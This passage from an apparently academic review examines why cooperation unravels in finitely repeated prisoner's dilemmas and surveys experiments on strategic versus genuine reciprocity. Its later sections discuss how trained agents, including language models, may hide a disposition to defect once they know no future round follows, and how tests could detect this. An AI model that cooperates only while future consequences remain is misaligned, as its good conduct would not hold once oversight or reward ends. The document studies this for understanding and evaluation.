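Experience can also lead players to adopt later thresholds. Suppose both players have cooperated so far, more than one round remains, and one player is deciding whether to defect now or in the next round. Waiting gains 2 points if the partner would cooperate in both rounds. It loses 2 points if the partner plans to defect in the next round, and 1 point if the partner defects now. A player who learns that most partners keep cooperating for at least two more rounds should therefore wait.

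Selten and Stoecker built both adjustments into a model of learning. A player whose partner defected first, or in the same round, may move the planned defection one round earlier. A player who defected first may move it one round later, because the partner might have cooperated for longer. Of the 585 times that students changed or kept their plans, only 21 went against the model.

Small differences in these tendencies can determine when players in a large simulated population plan to defect. In one set of simulations, players moved their planned defection later with probability 0.5 after defecting first, and earlier with probability 0.1 after a simultaneous defection. When the probability of moving it earlier after the partner had defected first was 0.355, nearly all planned defections stayed in the last three rounds. At 0.356, nearly all ended up in the first three. In a small group, the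 model eventually leads to complete defection, but Selten and Stoecker doubted that this result would hold if the model were changed slightly. Their data did not show whether the trend would continue or stop.

### How confident a player must be in the partner

Thresholds describe how cooperation ends, and to explain how often it begins, Embrey and colleagues use the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, a measure from research on games with a continuation probability. It is the probability that a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for the two strategies to earn the player the same expected payoff.

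The measure depends on the horizon and on two features of the payoffs. The first, g, is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are expressed as multiples of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

The standard payoffs give g = (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and ℓ = (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5.

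On this scale mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Two grim-trigger players earn H each. Always defecting against grim trigger earns 1 + g, all of it in the first round. Grim trigger against a partner who always defects earns −ℓ, and two players who always defect earn nothing. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, the two strategies are equally good when pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), so

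p = ℓ/((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

For the standard payoffs this is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 in a four-round game and 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06, in a ten-round game. The totals in points show where the difference comes from:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger, 4 rounds** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect, 4 rounds** | 8 | 4 |
| **Grim trigger, 10 rounds** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect, 10 rounds** | 14 | 10 |

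Trying to cooperate risks 1 point in both a four-round game and a ten-round game, but it could gain 4 points in the shorter game and 16 in the longer one. A player who thinks one partner in ten is a conditional cooperator should therefore start by cooperating in the ten-round game and defect in the four-round game.

The measure leaves out every strategy except these two. A self-interested player would do better than grim trigger by defecting in the last round, so the formula cannot describe an equilibrium. It is a rough guide to whether cooperation is worth attempting, and it predicts opening moves fairly well. These are the results of the new experiment:

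| Treatment | Confidence needed | Opening cooperation, games 1–15 | Opening cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle treatments, difficult payoffs with eight rounds and easy payoffs with four, would require the same confidence. They found no significant difference in opening cooperation between the two, and conclude that a longer horizon works mainly by making cooperation more valuable. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason backward through so many rounds, which would have made opening cooperation higher in the eight-round treatment.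 With only three sessions per treatment, though, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the 12-point gap in the later games is in the direction this older explanation predicts.

The horizon and the payoffs made little difference to cooperation in the last round. First-round cooperation in the later games ranged from 20 to 88 percent, but last-round cooperation was 3 or 4 percent in every treatment.

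### Whether cooperation survives long experience

Thirty games were too few to show where the unraveling would stop, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated much longer experiments. A simulated player holds beliefs about how common each strategy is, revises them after every game, and tends to choose a strategy that has a high expected payoff given those beliefs.

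With easy payoffs and eight rounds, cooperation in the first round was still above 80 percent after 1,000 simulated games. It was only 9 percent in round 5 and 1 percent in round 8, and the remaining cooperation was still declining slowly. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

The payoffs explain most of this contrast. When the researchers took the simulated students from the easy eight-round treatment and gave them the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. With easy payoffs, a player who defects somewhat too late loses little and so has little reason to defect earlier. With difficult payoffs and eight rounds, always defecting was the most profitable strategy from the first game to the last.

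In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) directly observed people gaining long experience with the game. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played an average of 375 games each. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, so g and ℓ were both 1.

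During the first week, players gradually began defecting in earlier rounds, much as in the shorter experiments. After day 7, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from one day to the next. From then on, the average first defection came at about round 8.2. Players cooperated in more than 84 percent of rounds throughout the experiment.

The players divided into two groups. Fifty-eight moved to earlier thresholds, typically from 10 to 9, 8 or 7. The other 36, almost 40 percent, hardly ever defected first. Mao and colleagues classed a player as a "resilient cooperator" if they used grim trigger in at least 80 percent of games from day 7 on. In an exit survey, 33 of the 36 described their own play this way. The resilient cooperators earned less than the other players every day from the second day on.

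Such a minority can stop the unraveling. Suppose that 40 percent of partners never defect first and that the other 60 percent all have a threshold of 8. A player who undercuts them with a threshold of 7 earns 46 points against either kind of partner. A player who waits until round 10 earns 52 against a persistent cooperator and 42 against the others, for the same average of 46. If the others have already moved to 7, undercutting them again earns 44 points, while waiting until round 10 earns an average of 44.8, so a self-interested player no longer gains by defecting earlier.

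When Mao and colleagues ran a simulation that assumed 40 percent of players were persistent cooperators, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. Without any persistent cooperators, it unraveled completely. The tipping point was about 10 percent, which a simple calculation also gives. Even if everyone else always defects, cooperating until round 10 earns 52 points against a persistent cooperator and 28 against a defector, compared with 34 and 30 for always defecting. The two strategies earn the same on average when one partner in ten is a persistent cooperator.

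The two studies' observations are consistent. Mao and colleagues' first day was about as long as one of Embrey and colleagues' sessions, and cooperation in the final rounds fell in both. The two groups disagree about what happens later. Mao and colleagues were responding to a 2015 draft of Embrey and colleagues' paper, which they read as predicting that cooperation would eventually unravel to zero. In the 2017 version, Embrey and colleagues write that they cannot rule out cooperation settling above zero. In their simulations, however, removing the most cooperative students sped up the unraveling only a little.

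A difference in the share of persistent cooperators could explain this. When two of them meet, both cooperate in the last round. If they made up 40 percent of the players, they would meet in 16 percent of games, which fits Mao and colleagues' finding that 15 to 20 percent of games contained no defection. In the later games of Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round treatment, only 3 percent of last-round choices were cooperative, so persistent cooperators made up at most about 17 percent of those students. The break-even share for that treatment, calculated as above, is also about 17 percent, so the students were at best on the borderline, where we would expect slow unraveling. Three of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students cooperated to the end as a matter of principle.

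It is unclear why persistent cooperation was so much more common in the month-long experiment. The game favored cooperation more than most, and the participants may differ from students. They could also work out that they would meet the same people again, although they never knew whom they were facing. In the exit survey, some persistent cooperators cited fairness or their partner's welfare, but others said cooperating was the rational choice in such a long experiment. These players may have seen each ten-round game as part of a longer interaction.

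## Telling strategic cooperation from cooperation valued for itself

In the later games of Embrey and colleagues' experiment, only 3 or 4 percent of last-round choices were cooperative. Both players choose at the same moment, so each has to guess what the other will do. Even a student who sincerely wanted to return cooperation would have defected in the last round if they expected their partner to defect. The low rate therefore doesn't show that nearly all the students had been cooperating as a strategy.

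With the standard payoffs, a player who values returning cooperation at 3 extra points prefers it to exploiting a cooperator, because it is worth 6 points rather than 5. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates in the last round, cooperating is worth 6q and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The player cooperates only if q is at least one half. After a few games in which most partners defected in round 10, this player will also defect in that round, despite preferring to cooperate with anyone who cooperates.

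A drop in cooperation at the end of a game, which experimenters call the endgame effect, can therefore have two causes. Instrumental reciprocators stop because cooperation no longer benefits them, and terminal reciprocators stop because they expect their partners to stop. Cooperation could collapse in the last round even if none of the players were instrumental reciprocators, as long as they all wrongly believed that the others were.

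Comparing repeated play against one partner with play against a series of strangers does not show whether people cooperate strategically or value cooperation for itself. People may cooperate less with strangers because they see no future benefit in cooperating, or because they expect strangers to cooperate less.

### Separate choices for a continuing game and a last period

In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) had 180 people at Tilburg University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with payoffs T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10 and a continuation probability of 0.60. In each period, one player (the first mover) chose before the other (the second mover), so the second mover did not have to guess the first mover's choice.

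In the main treatment, players submitted their choices before they knew whether the period was the last. A first mover made two choices, one in case the game continued and one in case it ended. A second mover made four, because they also chose separate responses to cooperation and defection. The computer then revealed whether the game continued, and each player learned what their partner had done but not what the partner would have done otherwise.

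The most informative choice is the second mover's response to cooperation in the last period. It takes effect only if the first mover has cooperated, so expectations about the first mover cannot influence it. A second mover who returns cooperation while the game continues but defects here has been cooperating for strategic reasons. Reuben and Suetens call this strategy reputation building. The table shows how often the 30 second movers in the main treatment chose each strategy, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

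| Second mover's strategy | Continues, partner cooperates | Continues, partner defects | Last period, partner cooperates | Last period, partner defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional defection** | D | D | D | D | 44% |
| **Reputation building** | C | D | D | D | 33% |
| **Strong reciprocity** | C | D | C | D | 6% |
| **Unconditional cooperation** | C | C | C | C | 5% |
| **All others** | | | | | 13% |

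Reputation building accounted for 57 percent of second movers' cooperative acts, unconditional cooperation for 17 percent and strong reciprocity for 14 percent.

The 6 percent figure for strong reciprocity understates how many second movers kept cooperating, because it leaves out unconditional cooperators and some rarer strategies. Across all strategies, 48 percent of second movers returned cooperation while the game continued, but only 14 percent did so both then and in the last period. About seven in ten of those who returned cooperation earlier therefore stopped in the last period, even though their partner had just cooperated.

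Some defectors may still have valued cooperation for itself, but less than the 11 points they gained by defecting. Six percent of the 30 participants is about two people, so the experiment shows that strong reciprocity was uncommon in this group but is too small to estimate its share precisely.

Reuben and Suetens ran two control treatments, each with 30 pairs, to check whether asking people for hypothetical choices changed their behavior. In both, players learned before each period whether it was the last. In one, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before responding, as in ordinary play. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the three treatments, although groups this small would reveal only large differences. The hypothetical choices were useful because, when second movers responded to actual choices, only 8 of the 30 ever faced a partner who had cooperated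 in the last period.

### Why the strategists cooperated at all

Reuben and Suetens chose payoffs for which the threshold for δ is (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.61. Since δ was 0.60, two players who knew each other to be selfish could not sustain cooperation. A selfish player could still hope that the partner was a sincere reciprocator, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

Under simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover does better by building a reputation than by always defecting if more than 2.8 percent of first movers are sincere reciprocators. The required share is this small because δ was so close to the threshold. Given how first movers actually behaved, the two strategies were almost equally profitable, at 48.0 points for reputation building and 48.1 for unconditional defection.

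In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens later tested whether people build reputations only when doing so can earn them more. They used repeated games in which returning cooperation only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone trying to maximize their payoff, whatever they believe about their partner. This strategy was still one of the most common cooperative ones. People can therefore act like strategists without having calculated that it benefits them. Some may have brought into the laboratory a habit that usually benefits them elsewhere. What such people take as a sign that the relationship is ending may be more useful for predicting when they will defect than the payoffs are.

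### How much of the drop comes from expectations

In the main treatment, players' choices were cooperative 48 percent of the time for a continuing game and 15 percent of the time for a last period. Reuben and Suetens divide this drop of 32.9 percentage points into three parts:

| Source of the drop | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| **First movers expected second movers to defect** | 18.6 |
| **Second movers had been cooperating strategically** | 13.6 |
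| **Second movers responded to more defection by first movers** | 0.8 |

More than half of the drop comes from first movers, whose motives remain unknown. A first mover who cooperates in the last period gets 22 points if the second mover cooperates in return and 10 if not. Defecting brings 15 if the second mover also defects. Even a selfish first mover should cooperate, then, if the chance of getting cooperation back is at least 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. The actual chance was 21 percent, so a selfish first mover had good reason to defect, and so did a sincere one who did not want to be exploited.

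First movers were right to expect defection in the last period. Most second movers who had been willing to cooperate defected then, even when the first mover cooperated. If false expectations alone had caused the endgame effect, second movers would have kept returning cooperation and defected only in reply to defection. Reuben and Suetens conclude that the drop in cooperation closely resembles what would happen if all cooperation were strategic and first movers foresaw the final defection.

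The exact division depends partly on who happened to meet whom. When Reuben and Suetens used average cooperation rates instead of the actual pairings, the total drop was 30.1 points. Strategic second movers directly accounted for 8.9 of these, responses to defection for 2.6, and first movers for 18.6, the same as before. Strategic second movers thus account directly for 30 to 40 percent of the drop, and indirectly for much of the rest, because first movers anticipated their defection.

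### Favors in an announced last period

Cabral and colleagues designed a veto game in which players can accept a loss so that their partner gains more. The game also leaves players little to guess about their partner, who profits from the favor and has no reason to veto it. A player who refuses a loss in the last period is therefore probably not refusing out of fear of being exploited in that period.

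The experiment involved 132 students at New York University, who each played ten games with δ = 0.8. The first six periods of every game were certain to take place, with payoffs that shrank from period to period to imitate discounting. After that, chance decided when the game ended, and in two of the four treatments the experimenters announced the last period. These are the shares of losses that players accepted:

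| Treatment | Before the last period | In the last period |
|---|---|---|
| **New partner each game, end announced** | 19.4% | 11.2% |
| **New partner each game, end not announced** | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| **Same partner in all games, end announced** | 22.5% | 24.1% |
| **Same partner in all games, end not announced** | 19.7% | 23.9% |

When players had a new partner in each game, announcing the end reduced their acceptance of losses by about two fifths. Before the end, these players were also more generous than those who received no announcement. Cabral and colleagues suggest that because these players knew they would be told when the end came, they could be sure in every earlier period that a favor might still be returned.

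When players kept the same partner for all ten games, the announcement did not reduce their generosity. The same two people met again in the next game, so refusing a favor in the last period of one game could have lost them favors in the next. Sincere generosity would have produced the same result, so when partners will meet again, continued cooperation in a nominal last round is weak evidence that they value cooperation for itself.

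Cabral and colleagues also analyzed each player's decisions separately to test whether they depended on the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff or the partner's earlier kindness. Ninety-eight of the 132 players responded to their own payoff but not detectably to their partner's. Another 26 responded to both. The partner's kindness had a statistically significant effect in only 5 of 121 analyses, about as many as expected by chance.

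Kindness may have had a slower effect. In the treatment with fixed partners and no announcement, players whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. Cabral and colleagues (2014) still conclude that the sacrifices are broadly consistent with selfish, forward-looking reciprocity, but add that past kindness affects behavior in a subtler way. The slower effect does not settle the motive, because a grateful player and a strategist who had learned that this partner returned favors would both become more generous toward a kind partner.

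### Generosity outside the repeated game

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured generosity in a separate game and asked whether generous people were also the ones who cooperated. The 278 participants first played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. To imitate misunderstandings, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Each participant then played a dictator game, dividing 6 dollars between themselves and a stranger from a later study, who had no say in the split. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was 1.07 dollars.

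In the treatment where cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, constant defection was the only equilibrium. There, participants who gave money to the stranger cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often. In the other three treatments, where selfish players could sustain some cooperation, the estimated difference was 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants who kept all the money were, if anything, less likely to defect constantly in those treatments. Most participants also said they cooperated more to earn the most points in the long run than to help the partner, do the right thing or avoid upsetting the partner.

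The results of Dreber and colleagues suggest that an observer learns little about people's motives from watching them cooperate when cooperating is in their own interest. Generous and selfish people cooperate at similar rates then, but differ when the payoffs no longer support cooperation. The evidence for this contrast is limited, because only three sessions used the lowest payoffs and the difference between the treatments became significant only when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender and field of study.

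Giving in the dictator game is also an imperfect measure of terminal reciprocity. The recipient is a stranger who has done nothing for the giver, so the game measures unconditional altruism. Someone who gives nothing to strangers might still insist on returning a favor. Reuben and Suetens avoid this problem by observing strategic and terminal reciprocity in the same game.

### Cooperation with a machine

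Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, replaced the human partner with a computer and told participants that it would play grim trigger. Participants therefore didn't have to guess what their partner would do, and they had no person to be fair or grateful to. With payoffs of T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should always cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below.

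People still cooperated, and more often when the game was expected to last longer. First-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7 among students in the laboratory, and from 26 to 74 percent among online workers. People are unlikely to have cooperated out of concern for a computer's earnings, so this increase is good evidence that they can use cooperation purely as a strategy.

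The same experiment makes it harder to interpret cooperation that lowers a player's expected score. At δ = 0.1, constant cooperation earns about 83 points on average and defection about 123, yet between a tenth and a quarter of participants opened with cooperation. Between 40 and 54 percent of participants, depending on the group, cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer would never cooperate again. Confusion, inattention or habits from outside the laboratory could explain these choices, as well as some of the last-period cooperation in experiments with human partners. The rate of cooperation with a machine in a last round would give a baseline for such errors.

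Duffy and colleagues found that defection is ambiguous too. Many participants began by cooperating and defected later, although δ never changed during a game. At δ = 0.7, a participant who has cooperated so far can expect 250 points from continuing and 190 from defecting in any round. Participants seemed to be guessing which round would be the last and trying to defect in it, which the researchers call "end-timing". They did this more often with experience.

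End-timing could come from an instrumental player who is wrong about when the game will end, even though it looks like a loss of interest in cooperation. An experimenter who doesn't announce the last round therefore can't be sure when players expect the game to end. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made fewer errors overall, but they seemed to engage in end-timing more.

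### Sellers and mayors who know the end is near

Outside the laboratory, one side often knows that a relationship is ending before the other does. On eBay, buyers rate sellers after a sale and later buyers can see the ratings, so a seller who plans to stay has a reason to deliver what they promised. One who plans to leave could send poor goods or none at all, because the ratings would arrive too late to affect their sales.

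In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) tracked individual sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5 percent to −8 percent (from 7 to −7 percent in a 2006 version of the study), so reputation was worth protecting. Just before leaving the market, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

This is what one would expect if departing sellers stop making an effort, but bad ratings could also lead sellers to leave. A seller who falls ill or has trouble with a supplier may collect bad ratings, lose sales and then give up. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, which fits this explanation. Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers may therefore make less effort once their record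 is no longer perfect, even if they have no plans to leave. Separating these explanations would require knowing when each seller decided to leave.

Term limits fix in advance when a politician can no longer seek re-election. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so a second-term mayor cannot stand in the next election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used audits of municipalities that the federal government had selected by lottery, and found that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent less money than mayors who could not.

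Second-term mayors have also had more time than first-term mayors to learn how to steal, and they have won two elections. To account for political ability, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. They also compared them with first-term mayors who had previous political experience. The gap in corruption remained, which makes the lack of a future election a more likely explanation than experience or talent.

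The gap does not measure how many mayors are honest for instrumental reasons. Some second-term mayors hope for another office later, and courts can still punish them. Both prospects could restrain a purely selfish mayor and make the gap smaller than it would be without them. The study also compares group averages, so it cannot identify which mayors would have behaved differently if they had faced another election.

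### What a valid test needs

A test can separate the two motives in any agent, human or artificial, if it meets three conditions. First, the agent must know that its partner cooperates. Otherwise, it could be defecting to protect itself against a partner it expects to defect. An experimenter can meet this condition by letting the agent move second, as Reuben and Suetens did, or by giving it a partner whose strategy it knows.

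The agent must also know that the round is the last and that nothing of value later depends on it. Announcing the last round is not enough if the same partner returns in another game or if later partners will hear what happened. A game with an uncertain end cannot replace one with a known last round, because the agent may be acting on its own guess about when the game will stop.

Finally, the experimenter must observe the same agent, with the same history, both when the game continues and when it ends. People remember the first condition when they face the second, unless they submit both choices at once. A researcher can give a language model the same history twice and change only the announcement of whether the game will continue.

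When all three conditions hold, an agent whose partner cooperates can show four patterns. The last column gives their approximate shares among Reuben and Suetens's second movers:

| Game continues | Last round | Likely explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Defects | Instrumental reciprocity, with any terminal motive worth less than the gain from defecting | 34% |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | A terminal motive worth at least that gain, or an error | 14% |
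| Defects | Defects | Neither motive is strong enough | 45% |
| Defects | Cooperates | Probably an error | 7% |

Neither motive readily explains why 7 percent of second movers cooperated only in the last period (last row). Their choices may have been mistakes, and so may some of those made by the 14 percent who cooperated in both conditions (second row). Repeating the test would help distinguish mistakes from motives, since errors should vary more from one trial to the next than a stable motive does.

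Changing the gain from defecting would show how strong the terminal motive is. An agent that cooperates in the last round under the standard payoffs, where T is 5, values returning cooperation at 2 points or more. If it defects when the experimenter raises T to 8 for that round, it values this at 5 points at most.

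## What learning by repeated play installs in an agent

Reuben and Suetens could sort people by how they behaved in a last period, but could not trace how those people came to behave that way. The designers of an artificial agent control what it learns from, and can reward it over thousands of repeated games until it reliably reciprocates cooperation. But the reward depends only on the agent's moves, and different dispositions can produce the same moves.

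### Three dispositions with the same record

A horizon-tracking policy, which defects when too little of the game remains, is a form of instrumental reciprocity. An agent can follow this policy without calculating anything, because it may have learned only that defecting earns more after a cue such as "last round". Terminal reciprocity comes from a concern for the partner or for fairness.

An agent with a habit of reciprocating answers cooperation with cooperation, whatever it knows about the remaining rounds. This habit is neither instrumental reciprocity nor reciprocity valued for its own sake, because an agent acting on it neither gains from cooperating in a last round nor values doing so.

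Suppose designers train an agent in games with δ = 0.9 and stop each game without warning. Every round then has the same expected future, so all three dispositions lead the agent to return cooperation every time. They earn the same reward, so training on reward alone can't select among them. More games won't help, because none of them contains the situation in which the dispositions lead to different behavior. Which disposition the agent learns depends on other factors, such as what it had learned before, which rules its architecture picks up most easily, and whether tracking the future uses resources that count against the agent.

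The dispositions come apart once the agent knows that its partner cooperates and that no round will follow:

| Disposition | End hidden | Known last round, T = 5 | Known last round, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon-tracking policy** | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Habit** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Concern worth 3 points** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

Announcing the last round during training would let designers tell these dispositions apart, but it would also tend to remove the two that keep an agent cooperating. An agent acting on habit or concern would earn 3 points in that round instead of the 5 it could get by defecting, so the reward would push it toward defecting. To find out which disposition an agent has without changing it, designers must observe its choice in an announced last round and keep that round out of the training.

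### A three-round example

Suppose a learner plays three rounds at a time against a partner who always uses grim trigger. These are its most useful options:

| Learner's moves | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 3 + 3 + 5 | 11 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 3 + 5 + 1 | 9 |
| Defect, defect, defect | 5 + 1 + 1 | 7 |

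A learner that sees the round number can learn a separate move for each round. In round 3, if the partner is still cooperating, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. In round 2, cooperating is worth 3 + 5 = 8 and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6. In round 1, cooperating is worth 3 + 8 = 11 and defecting is worth 7. The learner can find these values by trial and error, without reasoning about the partner, and it ends up cooperating twice and then defecting. It doesn't start defecting earlier because the partner never adapts. If both players were learning, each could gain by defecting before the other does, as people do in experiments.

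A learner that gets the same input in every round, with no round number and no record of past moves, has to follow one rule throughout. It can earn 9 points by always cooperating or 7 by always defecting. Randomizing doesn't help, because a learner that cooperates with probability q in each round expects 7 + 3q² − q³ points, which rises steadily from 7 at q = 0 to 9 at q = 1. For this learner, a fixed end is no different from a random one. A game that continues after each round with probability δ = 2/3 also lasts three rounds on average, and constant cooperation and constant defection earn the same 9 and 7 points on average.

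A learner that remembers every move can count the rounds, so removing the round number is not enough to hide the end of the game. Even a learner that can only recognize the opening round and see its partner's last move can do better than constant cooperation. It cooperates first, then cooperates half the time as long as its partner does, and defects once its partner has defected, which earns 9.5 points on average. Designers who want to hide the end therefore also have to vary the length of the game.

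Suppose someone tells the always-cooperating learner, "This is the last round." One policy ignores the announcement and earns 9 points, while another defects in response and earns 11. Both earned 9 in training, where nobody ever made the announcement, so the training gives no reason to expect one response over the other. A simple program might not be able to process the sentence. A language model has also been trained on other text that discusses last rounds, which may determine how it responds.

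### Time limits in reinforcement learning

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents often let an agent act for a fixed number of steps and then reset its environment. They face a similar choice about whether to show the agent how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that did not.

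None of their tasks involved a partner, but the simplest resembles the three-round game. The agent can stay put and earn nothing, or jump once, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the final step. An agent can learn this plan if it sees the remaining time, but otherwise its best policy is never to jump.

Agents that could not observe the remaining time could also learn to act when acting had become pointless. In a small grid where each move lost 1 point and the two goals were worth 20 and 50, such an agent moved toward the nearest goal even when it had too little time to get there, while an agent that could observe the time stayed put. Observing the time also carried a risk. A simulated robot that was rewarded for hopping forward and could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the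 end, a "photo finish" that would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued.

For tasks that should go on indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the time limit as an interruption. At each cutoff, the learning algorithm adds the agent's estimate of what it would have earned afterward. With this correction, a robot trained for only 200 steps at a time learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

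The same correction would change what an agent learns in round 3 of the example. If designers treat the cutoff as an interruption of a game with δ = 0.9, cooperating in round 3 is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14, as in any other round. The agent then learns to cooperate right up to the cutoff. But it cooperates because its estimates include points from later rounds, so a credible announcement that no rounds will follow could still make it defect.

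### Selection when the last round is fixed

Evolutionary models replace the single learner with a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989), cooperation in a game of fixed length is "ultimately exploited and extinguished". Before then, the population can nearly stabilize, and partial cooperation can flourish for long periods. Someone who stopped a simulation during such a period could easily mistake the cooperation for a permanent result.

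Nachbar also explains that Robert Axelrod's well-known simulation favored cooperation because Axelrod had restricted the strategies available to players. This restriction created equilibria of pure cooperation and left none of pure defection. In the three-round game, for example, a player who always defects in a population of grim-trigger players earns 7 points, while the others earn 9 against each other, so always defecting does not spread. If a strategy that defects only in round 3 becomes available, it earns 11 and spreads. Endgame defection can spread only if some members of the population can tell which round is last.

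### Selection when the end is uncertain

Animals and people rarely know that they will never meet a partner again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw an imperfect cue about which kind of pairing it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout.

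The two possible mistakes have very different costs. In one set of simulations, cooperating cost an agent 1 point and gave its partner 3. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the agent earns the following:

| | Single meeting | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 20 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 3 |

An agent loses 1 point if it mistakes a single meeting for a ten-round relationship, and 17 points if it makes the opposite mistake. Let w be the chance that an apparently single meeting will last ten rounds. Cooperating yields an expected 20w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 18w points and defecting yields 3, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/18, or about 6 percent. For five-round relationships, the threshold is 1/8.

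In the first set of simulations, agents judged whether a meeting was one-time as accurately as the cues allowed, and selection could change how often they cooperated when they believed it was. This rate started close to zero. When the belief was wrong 16 percent of the time, agents evolved to cooperate in 87 percent of the meetings they believed were one-time if relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96 percent if they averaged ten. When the belief was wrong 7 percent of the time and relationships averaged ten rounds, they cooperated in 47 percent.

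In a second set, agents always defected when they believed a meeting would not be repeated, but selection could change how much evidence they needed before believing it. They came to need very strong evidence. In one example, they cooperated in about 60 percent of one-time meetings and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

The difference between these two kinds of agent matters when a last round is announced. Agents in the first simulations are generous even when they believe that nothing will follow, while agents in the second are selfish but reluctant to believe it, so strong enough evidence would make them defect. Selection for the same benefit produced generosity in both cases. The first result also depends on a simplification, because one number determined how an agent acted whenever it believed a meeting was one-off, whether it was barely persuaded or almost sure. An agent that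 could adjust its behavior to how certain it was would have no payoff reason to cooperate at w = 0.

The size of the effect depends on how much an agent loses by defecting first. Agents in the model could not defect once and then make amends. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that did so would earn 3 points, then −1 while the partner retaliated, then 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 18, only 2 fewer than constant cooperation. Cooperating at the first meeting would then be better only if the chance of meeting again were above one third, so a 16 percent chance would not justify it. If partners use grim trigger, amends are impossible and the original calculation holds. Delton and colleagues found that generosity also evolved when grim trigger replaced tit-for-tat.

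Researchers disagree about whether the model explains human generosity. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, argues that it doesn't, and that it instead shows the benefits of a psychology built for following norms. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, defend the explanation by distinguishing why selection favored a trait from the psychology that resulted. For example, a taste for rich food spread because calories were scarce, but people still have it when food is plentiful. Similarly, a disposition that spread because reciprocity was beneficial may persist when reciprocity no longer is.

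In *Evolution of Generosity*, a summary of the study for general readers, Delton and colleagues extend the argument to games with a known end. They predict that uncertainty about how long encounters will continue will select for more cooperation than backward induction allows, but their simulations did not include games of fixed length. The prediction also applies only where the uncertainty is real. An agent trained on games whose length it can always determine would be in the situation Nachbar simulated.

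### Would more deliberation bring defection back?

An agent that cooperates from habit might stop if it thought about its situation. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models the evolution of agents that can decide by intuition or by deliberation. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) describes and extends this model.

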